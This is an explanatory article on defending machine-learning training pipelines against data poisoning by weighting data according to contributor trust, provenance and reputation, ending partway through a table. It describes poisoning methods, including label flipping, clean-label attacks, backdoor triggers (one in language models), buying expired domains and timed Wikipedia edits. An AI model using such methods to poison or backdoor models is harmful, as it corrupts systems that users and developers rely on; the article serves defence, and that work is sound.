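# Weighting training data by contributor trust as a defence against data poisoning

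## Data poisoning and what a training pipeline knows about its contributors

Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to a machine-learning model's training data in order to change what the model learns. The attacker needs no access to the model. Many systems train on material from outsiders, and Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) pointed out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that an attacker can get malicious data into such a system just by opening a user account. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, which targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms.

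Many defences look only at the examples, checking whether the label fits or whether the picture or text resembles the rest. But a training pipeline (the software and staff that collect data, check it and feed it to the model) often also holds records about the contributor that supplied each example, such as the account behind an upload, the result of an audit, or the quality of earlier submissions. A contributor can be a person, an account, a device, an institution or a website. A defence can turn records about contributors into a trust weight, a number that sets how much each example counts in training.

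### What one example does to a model

*Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning* opens with a supplier whose promotional emails stop reaching a customer. A competitor has flooded the customer with spam that contains the supplier's name, so the customer's spam filter now treats the name as a sign of spam.

A simple spam filter stores a number for each word, adds up the numbers for the words in a message, and converts the total into a probability that the message is spam. These numbers are the model's parameters. If they all start at zero, every message gets a probability of 0.5. Training uses messages with known labels (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate) to adjust the parameters so that the probabilities move towards the labels.

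The gradient of an example determines the direction and size of the shift that the example would cause. It points towards larger error, so training steps the opposite way. For a filter of this kind, the gradient on a word that occurs once in the message is the predicted probability minus the label. Six genuine promotions from Harlow each have a gradient of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 on the word "Harlow", and together they push its number down by 3 units. The competitor's ten spam messages each have a gradient of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and together they push it up by 5. The net push is 2 units upwards, towards "spam".

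A sample weight multiplies an example's gradient before the trainer adds the gradients together:

total gradient = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

If the pipeline gives the competitor's messages a weight of 0.2, they push up by only 1 unit, the promotions still push down by 3, and Harlow's mail gets through. But if Harlow is a new sender and the pipeline also gives new senders a weight of 0.2, the pushes are 1 up and 0.6 down, and Harlow's mail no longer gets through. A weight of zero has the same effect as deleting the example. In a large neural network, the gradient is a list of millions or billions of numbers, but the weighting works the same way.

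### Kinds of poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), sorts attacks by their aim. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers a model's overall accuracy. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker submits examples with wrong labels, as when a group of accounts reports good mail as spam. Label flipping may require poisoning a large share of the data, according to NIST, but more careful attacks need less. Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error of a film-review classifier from 12 to 23 percent by adding 3 percent of poisoned data, despite a defence that removed outliers. Damage on that scale usually shows up in routine accuracy measurements.

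Targeted poisoning, such as the attack on Harlow, changes the model's output on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves its other outputs unchanged.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In the 2017 BadNets attack, which NIST lists as the first of this kind, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class they chose. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. A spammer could do much the same by reporting a batch of messages that share an odd phrase as legitimate, then using the phrase in real spam. Ordinary test data does not contain the trigger, so measured accuracy stays normal. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) cites a finding that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

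Clean-label poisoning is a method that can serve any of these aims. Every poisoned example carries a label that looks correct. The competitor's messages really were spam, so anyone who checked their labels would have approved them. This is common when someone other than the contributor labels the data. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform and antivirus tools then label them.

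Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how far this can go with images. Their attacker picks a target t, say a photograph of a fish that the model should mistake for a dog, and a base image b, an ordinary photograph of a dog. The attacker then searches for an image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

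Here f(x) is the network's internal representation of the image just before its final decision. The first term pulls x towards the fish in that space, the second keeps its pixels close to the dog, and β sets the balance between the two. A human labeller sees a dog and labels it "dog". When the model retrains, its decision boundary shifts to put the poisoned image on the dog side, and the nearby fish ends up on that side too.

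Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times with a different target each time, adding a single poisoned image to about 1,800 clean ones. Every attempt succeeded, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percent from 99.5 percent. The set-up favoured the attacker because only the last layer was retrained, and that layer had more parameters than there were training images. When the whole network was retrained, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60 percent of the time.

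### Why checks on content can miss correct-looking poison

Checking for wrong labels doesn't help when the labels are correct, so a person or a program has to notice the altered content. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested both. They recruited 48 professional annotators and gave each one a set of 1,000 images, a tenth of which were poisoned. The annotators caught about 92 percent of the images with flipped labels. When the attack had altered only the image, they missed more than 86 percent of the poisoned images, and random guessing would have missed about 90 percent. They also flagged 9 percent of the clean images. All the images came from one low-resolution collection, and sharper ones might be easier to judge.

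The automated tools were inconsistent. Zeng and colleagues used each of five outlier-detection methods to select the 100 images it rated cleanest in the class under attack. Against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, a random selection would have contained 90 clean images. Three of the five methods did worse than that, and the selection from one of them contained no clean images.

Such a filter is vulnerable partly because it estimates what is normal from the same data the attacker has been adding to. Steinhardt and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When the filter used the true centre of each class, they could guarantee an error of no more than 7 percent, even after an attacker added 30 percent poisoned data. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could raise the error to 40 percent.

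Content checks can still detect some poisoned data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares each training image with a small set of images that experts have already marked as clean or poisoned. On a standard image benchmark, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images under every targeted clean-label attack tested, and discarded less than 2 percent of the training data. However, it needs someone to identify a few poisoned images first, so it relies on information from outside the unexamined images.

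### Signals besides content

Provenance is the record of where an example came from and what happened to it on the way. In W3C's *PROV-DM*, a standard for such records on the web, provenance covers the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data. All examples that share a provenance value, such as an account or sensor, form a source group. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, presents a defence based on provenance.

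How far a defender can rely on the record depends on who writes it. If the contributor fills in the "source" field, an attacker can write anything there. If the server logs the account, the attacker has to take over that account. If a device signs its readings with a cryptographic key, the attacker has to steal the key or take over the device. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes cryptographic protection of this sort for training data.

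Even an accurate record of a source can become misleading when the source changes owners. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each trainer downloads the pictures separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve new pictures from the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 percent of either of two such datasets for 60 dollars. They propose publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of each file, alongside its address. Checking the hash detects replaced pictures, but it also rejects pictures that the site has only resized.

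A verification score, v, is a number from 0 to 1 for how well an independent party, such as a reviewer, an auditor or a second laboratory, has checked the contributed data. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), whose *ANML* method combines several of these signals into one weight, suggest 0.90 to 0.95 for data that an independent party has reproduced and 0.20 to 0.30 for data that only the contributor vouches for. An attacker cannot set v directly without forging a credential, but may be able to fool the checker. If checking means looking at the pictures, the results of Zeng and colleagues suggest that most clean-label poison would pass with a high v.

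Reputation, written r, is also a number from 0 to 1 and measures the contributor's past record. It is separate from verification, since a hospital with an excellent record can still send in a batch that nobody has checked. The pipeline computes r from earlier submissions, so an attacker cannot set it directly. However, he can earn a high score by sending good data for long enough, or escape a bad one by opening a new account. Zahn and colleagues start newcomers at 0.30 to 0.50 because there is no evidence about them either way.

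The gradient-agreement score, q, also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close an example's gradient is to those of other examples. The trainer computes it during training without knowing who the contributor is. But the attacker writes the example and so shapes its gradient. On the word "Harlow", the competitor's ten messages agree perfectly with one another and outnumber the six promotions, so a score that rewards agreement with the majority would favour the poison. Zahn and colleagues add that the gradient of a carefully validated dataset can look just like that of an anonymous one. Because q is derived from the content of the examples, it is not a trust signal, a term that covers only scores drawn from provenance, verification or reputation.

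### Where contributors are identifiable

Sensors are perhaps the easiest case, since an operator can give each one a fixed identity, but an identified sensor can still send false data. NIST describes attack detectors in industrial plants that operators retrain on data from daily operation. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later overlooks the real attack. With crowd workers and ordinary users, the pipeline records data by account, and one person can hold many accounts.

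Hospitals are much easier to identify than the individuals inside them. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical insider who slips 250 poisoned scans into a training set of a million (0.025 percent) during routine work. They also argue that privacy law can hide the pattern that would expose such a person, because it limits comparisons across patients and institutions.

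In federated learning, contributors keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. The server can tell which participant sent an update but cannot inspect the data behind it, and Abtahi and colleagues give this as one reason poisoning is hard to trace to its source. Updates from honest participants also differ, as those from a children's hospital and a cancer centre would. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* notes that this natural variation can hide malicious updates.

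Websites have domain names and Wikipedia keeps a history of edits, but this information about contributors can come too late. Carlini and colleagues note that Wikipedia editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, whereas the copies used for training follow a predictable schedule. An attacker who edits a page just before it is copied gets the text into the dataset, and the later correction does not remove it.

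Much scraped text has no identifiable contributor. People copy text between pages, compilers merge collections, and the author's name gets lost. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative that documented ambiguous or missing metadata across widely used collections. Without a known contributor, the defender cannot assign a reputation score and must rely on content checks, gradient agreement and any verification the data itself has had.

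### What a trust weight has to achieve

Weighting data by trust helps only if it prevents more harm from poisoned data than it causes by discounting good data, so it can only hurt when there is no poison. On a small wine-classification dataset with no bad examples, Zahn and colleagues measured 1.9 percent error with equal weights and 2.9 percent with their trust-weighted method, which had discarded the lowest-weighted 30 percent of the data.

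The loss is unlikely to fall evenly. A newly opened clinic has a short record and few outside checks, but it may be the only source of data on its patients. Carlini and colleagues cite a related warning about web data, that careless filters tend to erase the experiences of marginalised people.

This loss is easy to overlook in an experiment. If the researcher marks only the attacker's examples as untrusted, the mark identifies the poison perfectly and distrusting those examples does no harm. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which concerns the stored memory of AI agents and not training data, includes a test designed to avoid this problem. The test contains no poison, and the correct answers arrive through the untrusted channel, so any drop in performance comes from distrusting good material.

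## Choosing what carries the trust: single examples or whole sources

A trust weight can apply to one example or to everything from one source. Judging a source's examples together can expose poison that nobody could spot in any one of them.

Suppose a mail provider lets users report each issue of a newsletter as spam or legitimate, and each honest report has a 0.5 chance of being "spam". An attacker who wants the newsletter blocked controls a fifth of the accounts, and every account reports on 100 issues. If the attacker's accounts always report spam, each of their reports looks the same as an honest spam report, but grouping the reports by account reveals the difference. An honest account reports spam about 50 times in 100, with a standard deviation of 5, so an account that reports it 100 times is ten standard deviations above the honest average.

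The attacker can hide by reporting spam only 55 times in 100, well within the range of honest accounts. But this raises the overall share of spam reports from 50 percent to only 51 percent, compared with 60 percent for the crude attack.

### How much grouping can reduce the error

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) analyses the general form of this problem. A trainer estimates a set of probabilities, such as how often people type each word after a given phrase. Each source supplies k samples, and a fraction e of the sources is malicious. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. In the newsletter example, an estimate of 60 percent spam and 40 percent legitimate is wrong by 0.1 on each, so the error is 0.2.

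If the trainer merges all the samples and ignores who sent them, the attacker can force an error of at least e, however much data there is. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives an argument for this. Suppose a word never occurs in honest data, and the attacker fills all his samples with it, so that it makes up a fraction e of the merged data. The result looks identical to honest data in which the word really has frequency e, so the trainer can't tell whether the true frequency is 0 or e. Those two possibilities are 2e apart on this measure, so any estimate must be off by at least e for one of them.

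Qiao and Valiant proved that the error can fall to the order of e/√k when the trainer knows which samples share a source and the honest sources agree. With e = 0.2 and k = 100, and leaving out constants, that gives

0.2 / √100 = 0.02

compared with 0.2 without grouping. The hidden newsletter attack causes exactly this much error, 0.01 on each of the two outcomes. The square root appears because a malicious source can hide only within the random variation of honest sources, and that variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. With four times as many samples per source, the attacker has half as much room. No method can do much better, since even with unlimited sources the attacker can keep the error at about e/√(2k), or 0.014 here.

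The result depends on more than half of the sources being honest and on each supplying at least k independent samples. There must also be enough sources, and the number needed grows with the number of possible outcomes. The malicious sources can send anything, even after seeing all the honest data. Honest sources may differ slightly from the common distribution, but a difference of up to η adds error of order η. A disagreement of 0.05 between honest sources would therefore matter more than the 0.02 error that the attacker can cause.

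The figure of 0.02 shows how the error scales and is not a guarantee. Qiao and Valiant's proof that the error can fall this far covers only values of e below 1/900, and the running time of their main algorithm grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Jain and Orlitsky found a much faster method and proved that it works with up to 40 percent malicious sources, though with a slightly larger error. However, their proof includes a constant of 100, so at e = 0.2 and k = 100 the guaranteed limit exceeds 2, the largest possible error. The method did much better in their simulations, where with 1,000 samples per source it was nearly as accurate as an estimator given the list of malicious sources in advance.

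Their method picks a set of outcomes, such as all spam reports, and computes each source's share of them. It ignores sources whose share is near the median and gives the others a score that rises with the square of their distance from it. It then deletes sources at random, with higher-scoring sources more likely to go, and repeats this with other sets of outcomes until the remaining sources vary about as much as chance would predict. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2020) describes a version that starts with equal weights and gradually lowers those of the sources that distort the estimate most. Neither method uses a contributor's past record, so the provenance record only has to show which samples came from the same source.

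In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) extended the idea from estimating probabilities to training classifiers. They define the distance between two sources as the largest difference between any single model's errors on the two. They keep a source if it is close to at least half of the others, then train on everything they kept. Under common conditions, the part of the error due to the attacker again shrinks in proportion to e/√k.

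They also proved that no robust method can provide this protection once a trainer has merged the sources. For some learning problems with a perfect solution, an attacker who controls a fifth of the sources has at least a 5 percent chance of causing more than 3 percent error, regardless of the amount of data. Each source has to supply more samples, since recruiting more sources doesn't solve the problem if the malicious fraction stays the same. The analysis ignores how much computation is needed, though, and searching all possible models for the largest difference would be impractical with a large neural network.

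### Testing a group by removing it

Baracaldo and colleagues take a more practical approach and check whether the model improves when they leave a group out. Their 2017 method assumes that the attacker can't forge provenance and that the trainer has some trusted examples. For data from sensors or other devices, the steps are:

1. Split the untrusted data by device.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without one device's examples.
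3. Measure the accuracy of both models on the trusted examples.
4. If the model trained without the device is more accurate, delete that device's data permanently. Then test the next device on what remains.

Keeping or discarding all of a device's data amounts to giving that device a weight of 1 or 0. One poisoned example may change the model too little to measure, but a device's poisoned examples have a larger effect together. Testing each device's examples as a group also saves computing time. An earlier defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests examples individually and has to retrain the model at least once for each.

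Baracaldo and colleagues compared the two defences on an artificial dataset with two classes. The attacker flipped labels and moved the mislabelled points towards the other class. Every device was either entirely honest or entirely malicious. The table gives some of their results as average accuracy, in per cent, on clean test data, where 50 is no better than guessing.

| Examples per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Removing devices | Calibrated RONI | Training on honest data only |
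|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4 | 80.2 | 73.5 | 87.3 |
| 10 | 20% | 50.1 | 75.4 | 50.6 | 90.5 |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8 | 83.4 | 89.0 | 93.1 |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1 | 72.8 | 65.9 | 93.0 |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8 | 88.0 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| 70 | 20% | 67.6 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 93.0 |

With 50 examples per device and 10 percent of devices compromised, the defence lowered accuracy from 85.8 to 83.4 percent. With 20 percent compromised, it raised accuracy from 62.1 to 72.8 percent. The results are uneven, so small differences deserve some caution. With 50 examples per device, the defended model scored 73.8 percent when 40 percent of devices were compromised, but 83.3 percent when half were.

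The method probably failed because it deletes a device whenever doing so improves accuracy, however slightly. Removing an honest device sometimes raises accuracy slightly by chance, and the trainer then loses all of that device's good data. When only a tenth of the devices are malicious, there are many honest devices to delete by mistake and less poison to remove. Baracaldo and colleagues also blame wrongly deleted groups and advise choosing the group size carefully.

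RONI, which judged single examples, did better than removing whole devices in both rows with 10 percent compromised and at least 50 examples per device. But that version of RONI had a calibration step and the device method had none, so these results don't show that judging single examples is better than judging whole devices.

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, later used trusted data to calibrate the threshold for removing a device's data. To estimate how much accuracy changes when honest data is removed, they take a device-sized batch of trusted examples, train with and without it, and repeat this 20 times. They then remove a device's data only if the resulting improvement exceeds the average change in those trials by more than one standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, about one honest device in six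 would still exceed that threshold, so a trainer with many honest devices may want a stricter one. With 100 examples per device and 300 trusted examples, the calibrated method generally beat RONI (Reject on Negative Impact), and it still improved the model when 70 percent of the devices were compromised.

The trusted set also has to be large enough. In Baracaldo and colleagues' 2017 experiments with 200 poisoned examples, the defence needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence. With 280, the defended model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on honest data.

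### Testing groups without trusted data

When the trainer has no trusted examples, he has to measure accuracy on data that may contain poison. Baracaldo and colleagues randomly split each device's data equally between a training set and an evaluation set. When they test a device, they remove its examples from both sets.

A small simulation shows why the evaluation set matters. Honest points lie along a line, and are usually labelled 1 above zero and 0 below it. A compromised device adds 30 points at positions 1 and 10, all labelled 0. These move the model's boundary from about zero to 2.84.

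Removing the device's points from training moves the boundary back to −0.20, which is almost right. But if its points stay in the evaluation set, measured accuracy falls from 82 to 78 percent, because the corrected model predicts 1 for the points at position 1, which the attacker labelled 0. The trainer would conclude that the device was useful and keep it. If he also removes its points from the evaluation set, accuracy rises from 82 to 93 percent and he excludes the device. He needs the provenance record to identify which evaluation examples came from the device.

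One compromised device can still protect another. In a similar simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, device A shifts the boundary, and device B adds mislabelled points between the true boundary and the false one. When the trainer removes A, the boundary moves back and B's points count as errors. Accuracy drops from 89 to 78 percent, so A appears legitimate. B can also place points that make a legitimate device look compromised. The test still catches B, so the proposed remedy is to retest the other devices each time a compromised one is found. With many devices this takes a lot of computation, because the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of devices.

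Testing groups one at a time can miss poison that several of them contain. Some methods trace an attack by removing one data owner at a time and checking whether the model's mistake disappears. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) showed in *UTrace* that duplicating the poison across just two owners can defeat this check, because one copy remains after either owner's data is removed. An attacker with many accounts could easily do this.

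The version without trusted data also tolerates much less poison. On images of handwritten 4s and 0s, it improved the model when less than a quarter of the data was poisoned and gave no benefit beyond that.

### When single examples are hard to judge

Zahn and colleagues tested whether judging contributors helps more when individual examples are harder to judge. They divided 1,797 small images of digits among ten workers, four of whom were malicious. In the easiest condition, the malicious workers shifted every label by five, so that a 2 became a 7. In the hardest, they swapped labels only between similar classes. Nine intermediate conditions mixed the two methods.

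To measure how visible the corruption was, the researchers ranked images by the model's error on each and correlated this ranking with actual corruption. The correlation fell from 0.84 with obvious corruption to 0.31 with subtle corruption. Over the same range, the improvement from judging samples fell from 57.5 to 16.7 percent, while the improvement from judging contributors rose from 74.3 to 87.8 percent.

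It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from grouping, because Zahn and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the contributor scores in this experiment. In their other experiments, they simulated verification and reputation scores using their knowledge of which data was bad, usually giving bad contributors low scores. If they did the same here, the contributor method had information about which data was bad that the sample method lacked. Its scores would then stay accurate however subtle the corruption became, and the experiment would mainly show that accurate trust scores help.

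They attribute the advantage to combining evidence across all of a worker's samples, which could produce a large gap by itself. If 40 percent of the images are corrupted, a correlation of 0.31 means that corrupted images score about two thirds of a standard deviation higher than clean ones on average, so the scores of single images overlap heavily. But an average over 100 images has only a tenth of the standard deviation, so the same difference becomes more than six standard deviations. Malicious workers would then be easy to separate from honest ones, provided that each worker's images were either all corrupted or all clean.

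A fairer test would score every image the same way, then compare using each image's own score with using the average score for its worker. Until someone runs it, the 87.8 percent is not good evidence of what a trainer would gain just by grouping examples.

### Which group to choose

It is usually best to group the data by whatever the attacker has to take over, because the poison will then be concentrated in a few groups. In credit card fraud, that is often the account. Baracaldo and colleagues point out that a fraudster can misreport a transaction but can't change which account it belongs to.

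Sensor readings are sometimes better grouped by location than by device, the obvious choice. Baracaldo and colleagues describe a regulator that places air sensors around factories to learn which emissions are harmful. A factory manager could release a harmful chemical next to the sensors on days when the city's air is clean, so that the model learns to treat the chemical as harmless. Each sensor's readings would still be accurate. Since the manager can reach every sensor at his own factory and none elsewhere, the factory is the better group.

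Grouping by the version of a device's firmware (its built-in software) makes sense if the attacker may have exploited a flaw in one release. The affected devices could belong to many unrelated owners, so grouping by owner would spread the evidence across many groups. But the same version may also run on many devices that nobody has attacked.

An institution such as a hospital supplies enough data for the trainer to judge its trustworthiness reliably, though an attack by one employee affects only part of that data. For web data, assigning trust by domain works well against attackers who buy expired domains. If a domain has changed hands, the trainer can split its pages by date so that the new owner's pages don't benefit from the old owner's record. Domains are too broad for sites where millions of people post, so it is better to assign trust by user account there if the trainer can see it.

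#### Groups too small to judge

Grouping examples by source gives no advantage when each source supplies one example, because e/√k then equals e. With four examples per source and e = 0.2, e/√k is still 0.1. Many online accounts contribute only a few items, so a trainer may have to combine accounts into larger groups or judge examples individually instead.

Even 100 examples can be too few if there are many possible outcomes. Jain and Orlitsky consider the case where all outcomes are equally likely. If an honest source supplies 100 words drawn this way from a vocabulary of 10,000, the differences between its word frequencies and the true ones add up to at least 1.98, out of a maximum of 2. Almost any honest source would look badly wrong on this measure. Their method avoids the problem by comparing the share of each source's examples that falls within a set of outcomes, which stays close to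 the true share if the source is honest.

When there are thousands of groups, removing one hardly changes the model. To address this, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest choosing 10 to 20 other groups at random and training on them with and without the group under test. The trainer repeats this several times with different selections and averages the results. The group under test then makes up a noticeable share of the data, but this requires more training runs.

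A mistake does more damage when groups are larger. Wrongly deleting the data from one device out of ten loses a tenth of the data. The trainer can limit the damage by combining provenance values, such as testing each pair of device and firmware version separately, but the smaller groups are harder to judge.

#### Groups that mix good and bad data

The experiments by Baracaldo and colleagues used devices that were entirely honest or entirely malicious, so they don't show how the method handles a device that sends both good and poisoned data. Suppose a hospital supplies 100,000 scans and an insider has altered 250 of them, or 0.25 percent. An average over all the scans would barely change. If the trainer did detect the problem and deleted all the hospital's data, 99,750 good scans would be lost.

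He could divide the hospital's data further, by department, uploader or date, if the records allow it. Rose and colleagues keep the data owner as the unit but don't average over all of an owner's examples. They start from a mistake made by the finished model and compare its gradient with the gradient of each training example. An owner's score depends only on its most relevant examples, so thousands of harmless ones don't dilute the few that caused the mistake. They report that this works against ten kinds of attack on image, text and malware data, even when only a small share of the data is poisoned. But the method identifies the owner only after someone has noticed the mistake, so it can't set weights for the first round of training.

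#### Honest groups that differ

Honest sources with different populations or equipment can look malicious when the trainer compares them with the rest. These differences also weaken the theoretical guarantees. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a result that when honest sources have different distributions, an attacker can do harm at least proportional to the fraction of sources he controls. The benefit of having many samples per source largely disappears, because the attacker can present his data as another honest variation.

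*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that when quality filters trained on Wikipedia and a similar web collection are used to select training data for language models, they tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. A trainer who scored whole websites with such a filter could exclude an entire community's writing without finding any poisoned data.

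Lowering a source's weight is less drastic than deleting its data. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) describes a method that gives more weight to sources resembling a trusted reference set but also favours spreading the weight according to how much data each source has. One setting controls the balance, from using all the data equally to using only the source closest to the reference set. The trainer chooses this setting by testing on the reference set, so the choice is only as good as that set. If the set contains no patients like those of a small rural clinic, the clinic's data will look unhelpful even when all of it is correct.

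## Scoring contributors by verification, track record and trusted examples

Once a trainer has decided which groups to judge, he can score each one in three ways. He can have someone check the data, which gives v. He can tally how the contributor's earlier submissions turned out, which gives r. Or he can compare the new data with examples he already trusts.

### Signed provenance

A score is only useful if it reaches the right contributor, so the trainer has to know where the data came from. Stokes and colleagues built a system called VAMP that ties a dataset to its origin:

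1. The creator of the dataset computes its hash. Changing even one character gives a different hash. If the dataset is large, the creator hashes it in chunks, so that the trainer can check each batch during training.
2. The creator puts the hashes in a manifest, a small file that also identifies the dataset and lists the datasets it came from.
3. The creator signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for identities online, has linked that key to the creator's name.
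4. Before training, the trainer checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

If someone alters the data after the creator signs it, the hashes no longer match. An attacker who also rewrites the manifest needs the private key to sign it. VAMP also records manifests in a public ledger to preserve their order of publication, because a signer could set their clock to a false date.

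Hashing and signing take little effort because software does both. IC3's *AI Data Security*, a 2025 guidance sheet from government agencies, recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking for AI data. But Stokes and colleagues assume that the computers, software tools and certificate authorities are secure. Their checks also detect only changes made after signing. If an insider alters 250 scans before the hospital signs the dataset, the signature will still be valid and every hash will match.

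C2PA, an industry coalition with a similar standard for photos and video, says that provenance alone doesn't show whether content is true. The record may also have gaps. If someone crops a picture with software that doesn't support the standard, the crop isn't recorded, and whoever signs the next version implicitly vouches for the crop.

A valid signature is therefore no reason to raise v. But it stops an attacker from submitting poisoned data under someone else's name, which makes the other scores more reliable.

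### Identity checks, expert review and reproduction

Zahn and colleagues propose these values of v:

| What supports the data | v |
|---|---|
| An independent party reproduced it | 0.90–0.95 |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 0.80–0.90 |
| Verified institutional affiliation | 0.60–0.70 |
| Only the contributor's word | 0.20–0.30 |
| Someone flagged or retracted it | 0.05–0.10 |

These numbers are assumed rather than measured from real contributors, so nobody knows whether data with a v of 0.9 is three times as reliable as data with a v of 0.3. A trainer could get better values by closely inspecting a random sample from each category and recording how much is bad.

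An identity check takes the least work of these, because the trainer does it once per contributor. It makes fake accounts harder to open, but it does not test the data. Zahn and colleagues define v as a measure of the data, yet they set it to at least 0.60 for a contributor with a verified affiliation. An insider at a known hospital would score at least twice as high as an honest outsider before anyone had looked at their scans.

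Expert review takes work on every example, and how much it helps depends on the attack. Suppose a batch of 1,000 images contains 100 poisoned ones, the trainer discards every image that a reviewer flags, and reviewers make errors at roughly the rates that Zeng and colleagues measured for professional annotators. If the attacker flipped labels, about 8 of the 826 remaining images are poisoned, so the share of poison falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. If the attacker altered only the images, about 86 of the 904 remaining images are poisoned, or 9.5 percent.

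Reproduction, in which a second laboratory collects the data again, can cost as much as the original work. It can reveal errors that no reviewer would see, such as a badly calibrated scanner. However, if the laboratory confirms only the overall result, it could easily miss a small attack, since 250 altered scans in 100,000 would hardly change an average. It would have to repeat the individual measurements to find the altered scans.

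### Turning a track record into a number

The usual formula for reputation comes from online marketplaces. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from the assumption that a contributor's chance of behaving well could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Each good or bad contribution then makes some values more likely than others. The result is a beta distribution, and its mean is the reputation score:

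r = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

This is the same as giving everyone one imaginary good contribution and one imaginary bad one at the start. Three cases show how it behaves:

- A newcomer has 1/2 = 0.50.
- After 20 good contributions, r is 21/22 = 0.95.
- After 20 good contributions and then 5 bad ones, r is 21/27 = 0.78.

The last contributor's five most recent contributions were all bad, yet the contributor still scores 0.78. The beta model assumes that behaviour stays the same over time, so the order of contributions doesn't affect the score (ElSalamouny et al., 2009).

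Jøsang and Ismail deal with this by gradually forgetting old behaviour. Before adding each new contribution, the trainer multiplies the counts of good and bad contributions by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, 20 good contributions count as 8.8 and give a score of 0.91. Five bad ones then lower the score to 0.55, compared with 0.78 without forgetting.

Forgetting also has drawbacks. With a factor of 0.9, the counts can't total more than 10, so even a contributor with a thousand good submissions can't score above 0.92. Bad behaviour loses weight too, so ten more good contributions would bring the score of 0.55 back up to 0.79. The factor applies per contribution, not per year, so an account that has long been idle keeps its old score, even if its owner has sold it.

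The trainer also has to decide what counts as one contribution. If each example counts as one, anyone can reach a score of 0.95 with 20 trivial uploads. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on more valuable transactions. They also allow mixed feedback, so a batch that is 90 percent correct could add 0.9 to the good count and 0.1 to the bad count.

### The cost to honest newcomers

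A newcomer needs eight good contributions in a row to reach a trust score of 0.90. A crowd worker might manage that in an hour, but a clinic that sends one dataset a year would need eight years, and until then its data would get less weight, however good it is.

A contributor with ten good and ten bad contributions has the same score as a newcomer, 0.50, but the trainer knows much less about the newcomer. Storing both counts, not just the score, lets the trainer send a newcomer's data for review and discount data from someone with a long mixed record.

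Zahn and colleagues start newcomers at 0.30 to 0.50. They give established contributors with a good record 0.70 to 0.90, and those with a history of poor data 0.10 to 0.30. These values are also assumptions. To protect newcomers, they recommend keeping r at 0.4 or above during the first ten contributions, but they did not use this rule in their experiments.

The rule would also protect attackers. Under the beta formula, ten bad contributions in a row give a score of 1/12, or about 0.08, and the minimum would raise this to 0.4. An attacker who opened a new account after every ten contributions would never score lower than that. Jøsang and Ismail avoid the problem by assuming that nobody can change identity. That assumption is reasonable for hospitals, where a trainer can safely be generous to newcomers, but not for free online accounts.

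### Who decides that a past contribution was good

The formula needs someone to mark each past contribution as good or bad. *Towards Trust and Reputation as a Service in a Blockchain-based Decentralized Marketplace* (2024) points out that a reputation service depends on the quality of its feedback, and that different buyers may rate similar experiences very differently.

Some feedback is dishonest. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. To limit the effect of dishonest feedback, Jøsang and Ismail discount each rating according to the rater's own reputation. The weight given to praise rises from zero for a rater with no record to almost full weight for one with 1,000 good marks.

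In a training pipeline the marks may come from reviewers, and then the reputation score repeats their mistakes. Suppose three contributors each send 100 images, and reviewers make errors at the rates that Zeng and colleagues measured:

| Contributor | Images marked good | r |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 91 | 0.90 |
| Sends only flipped labels | 8 | 0.09 |
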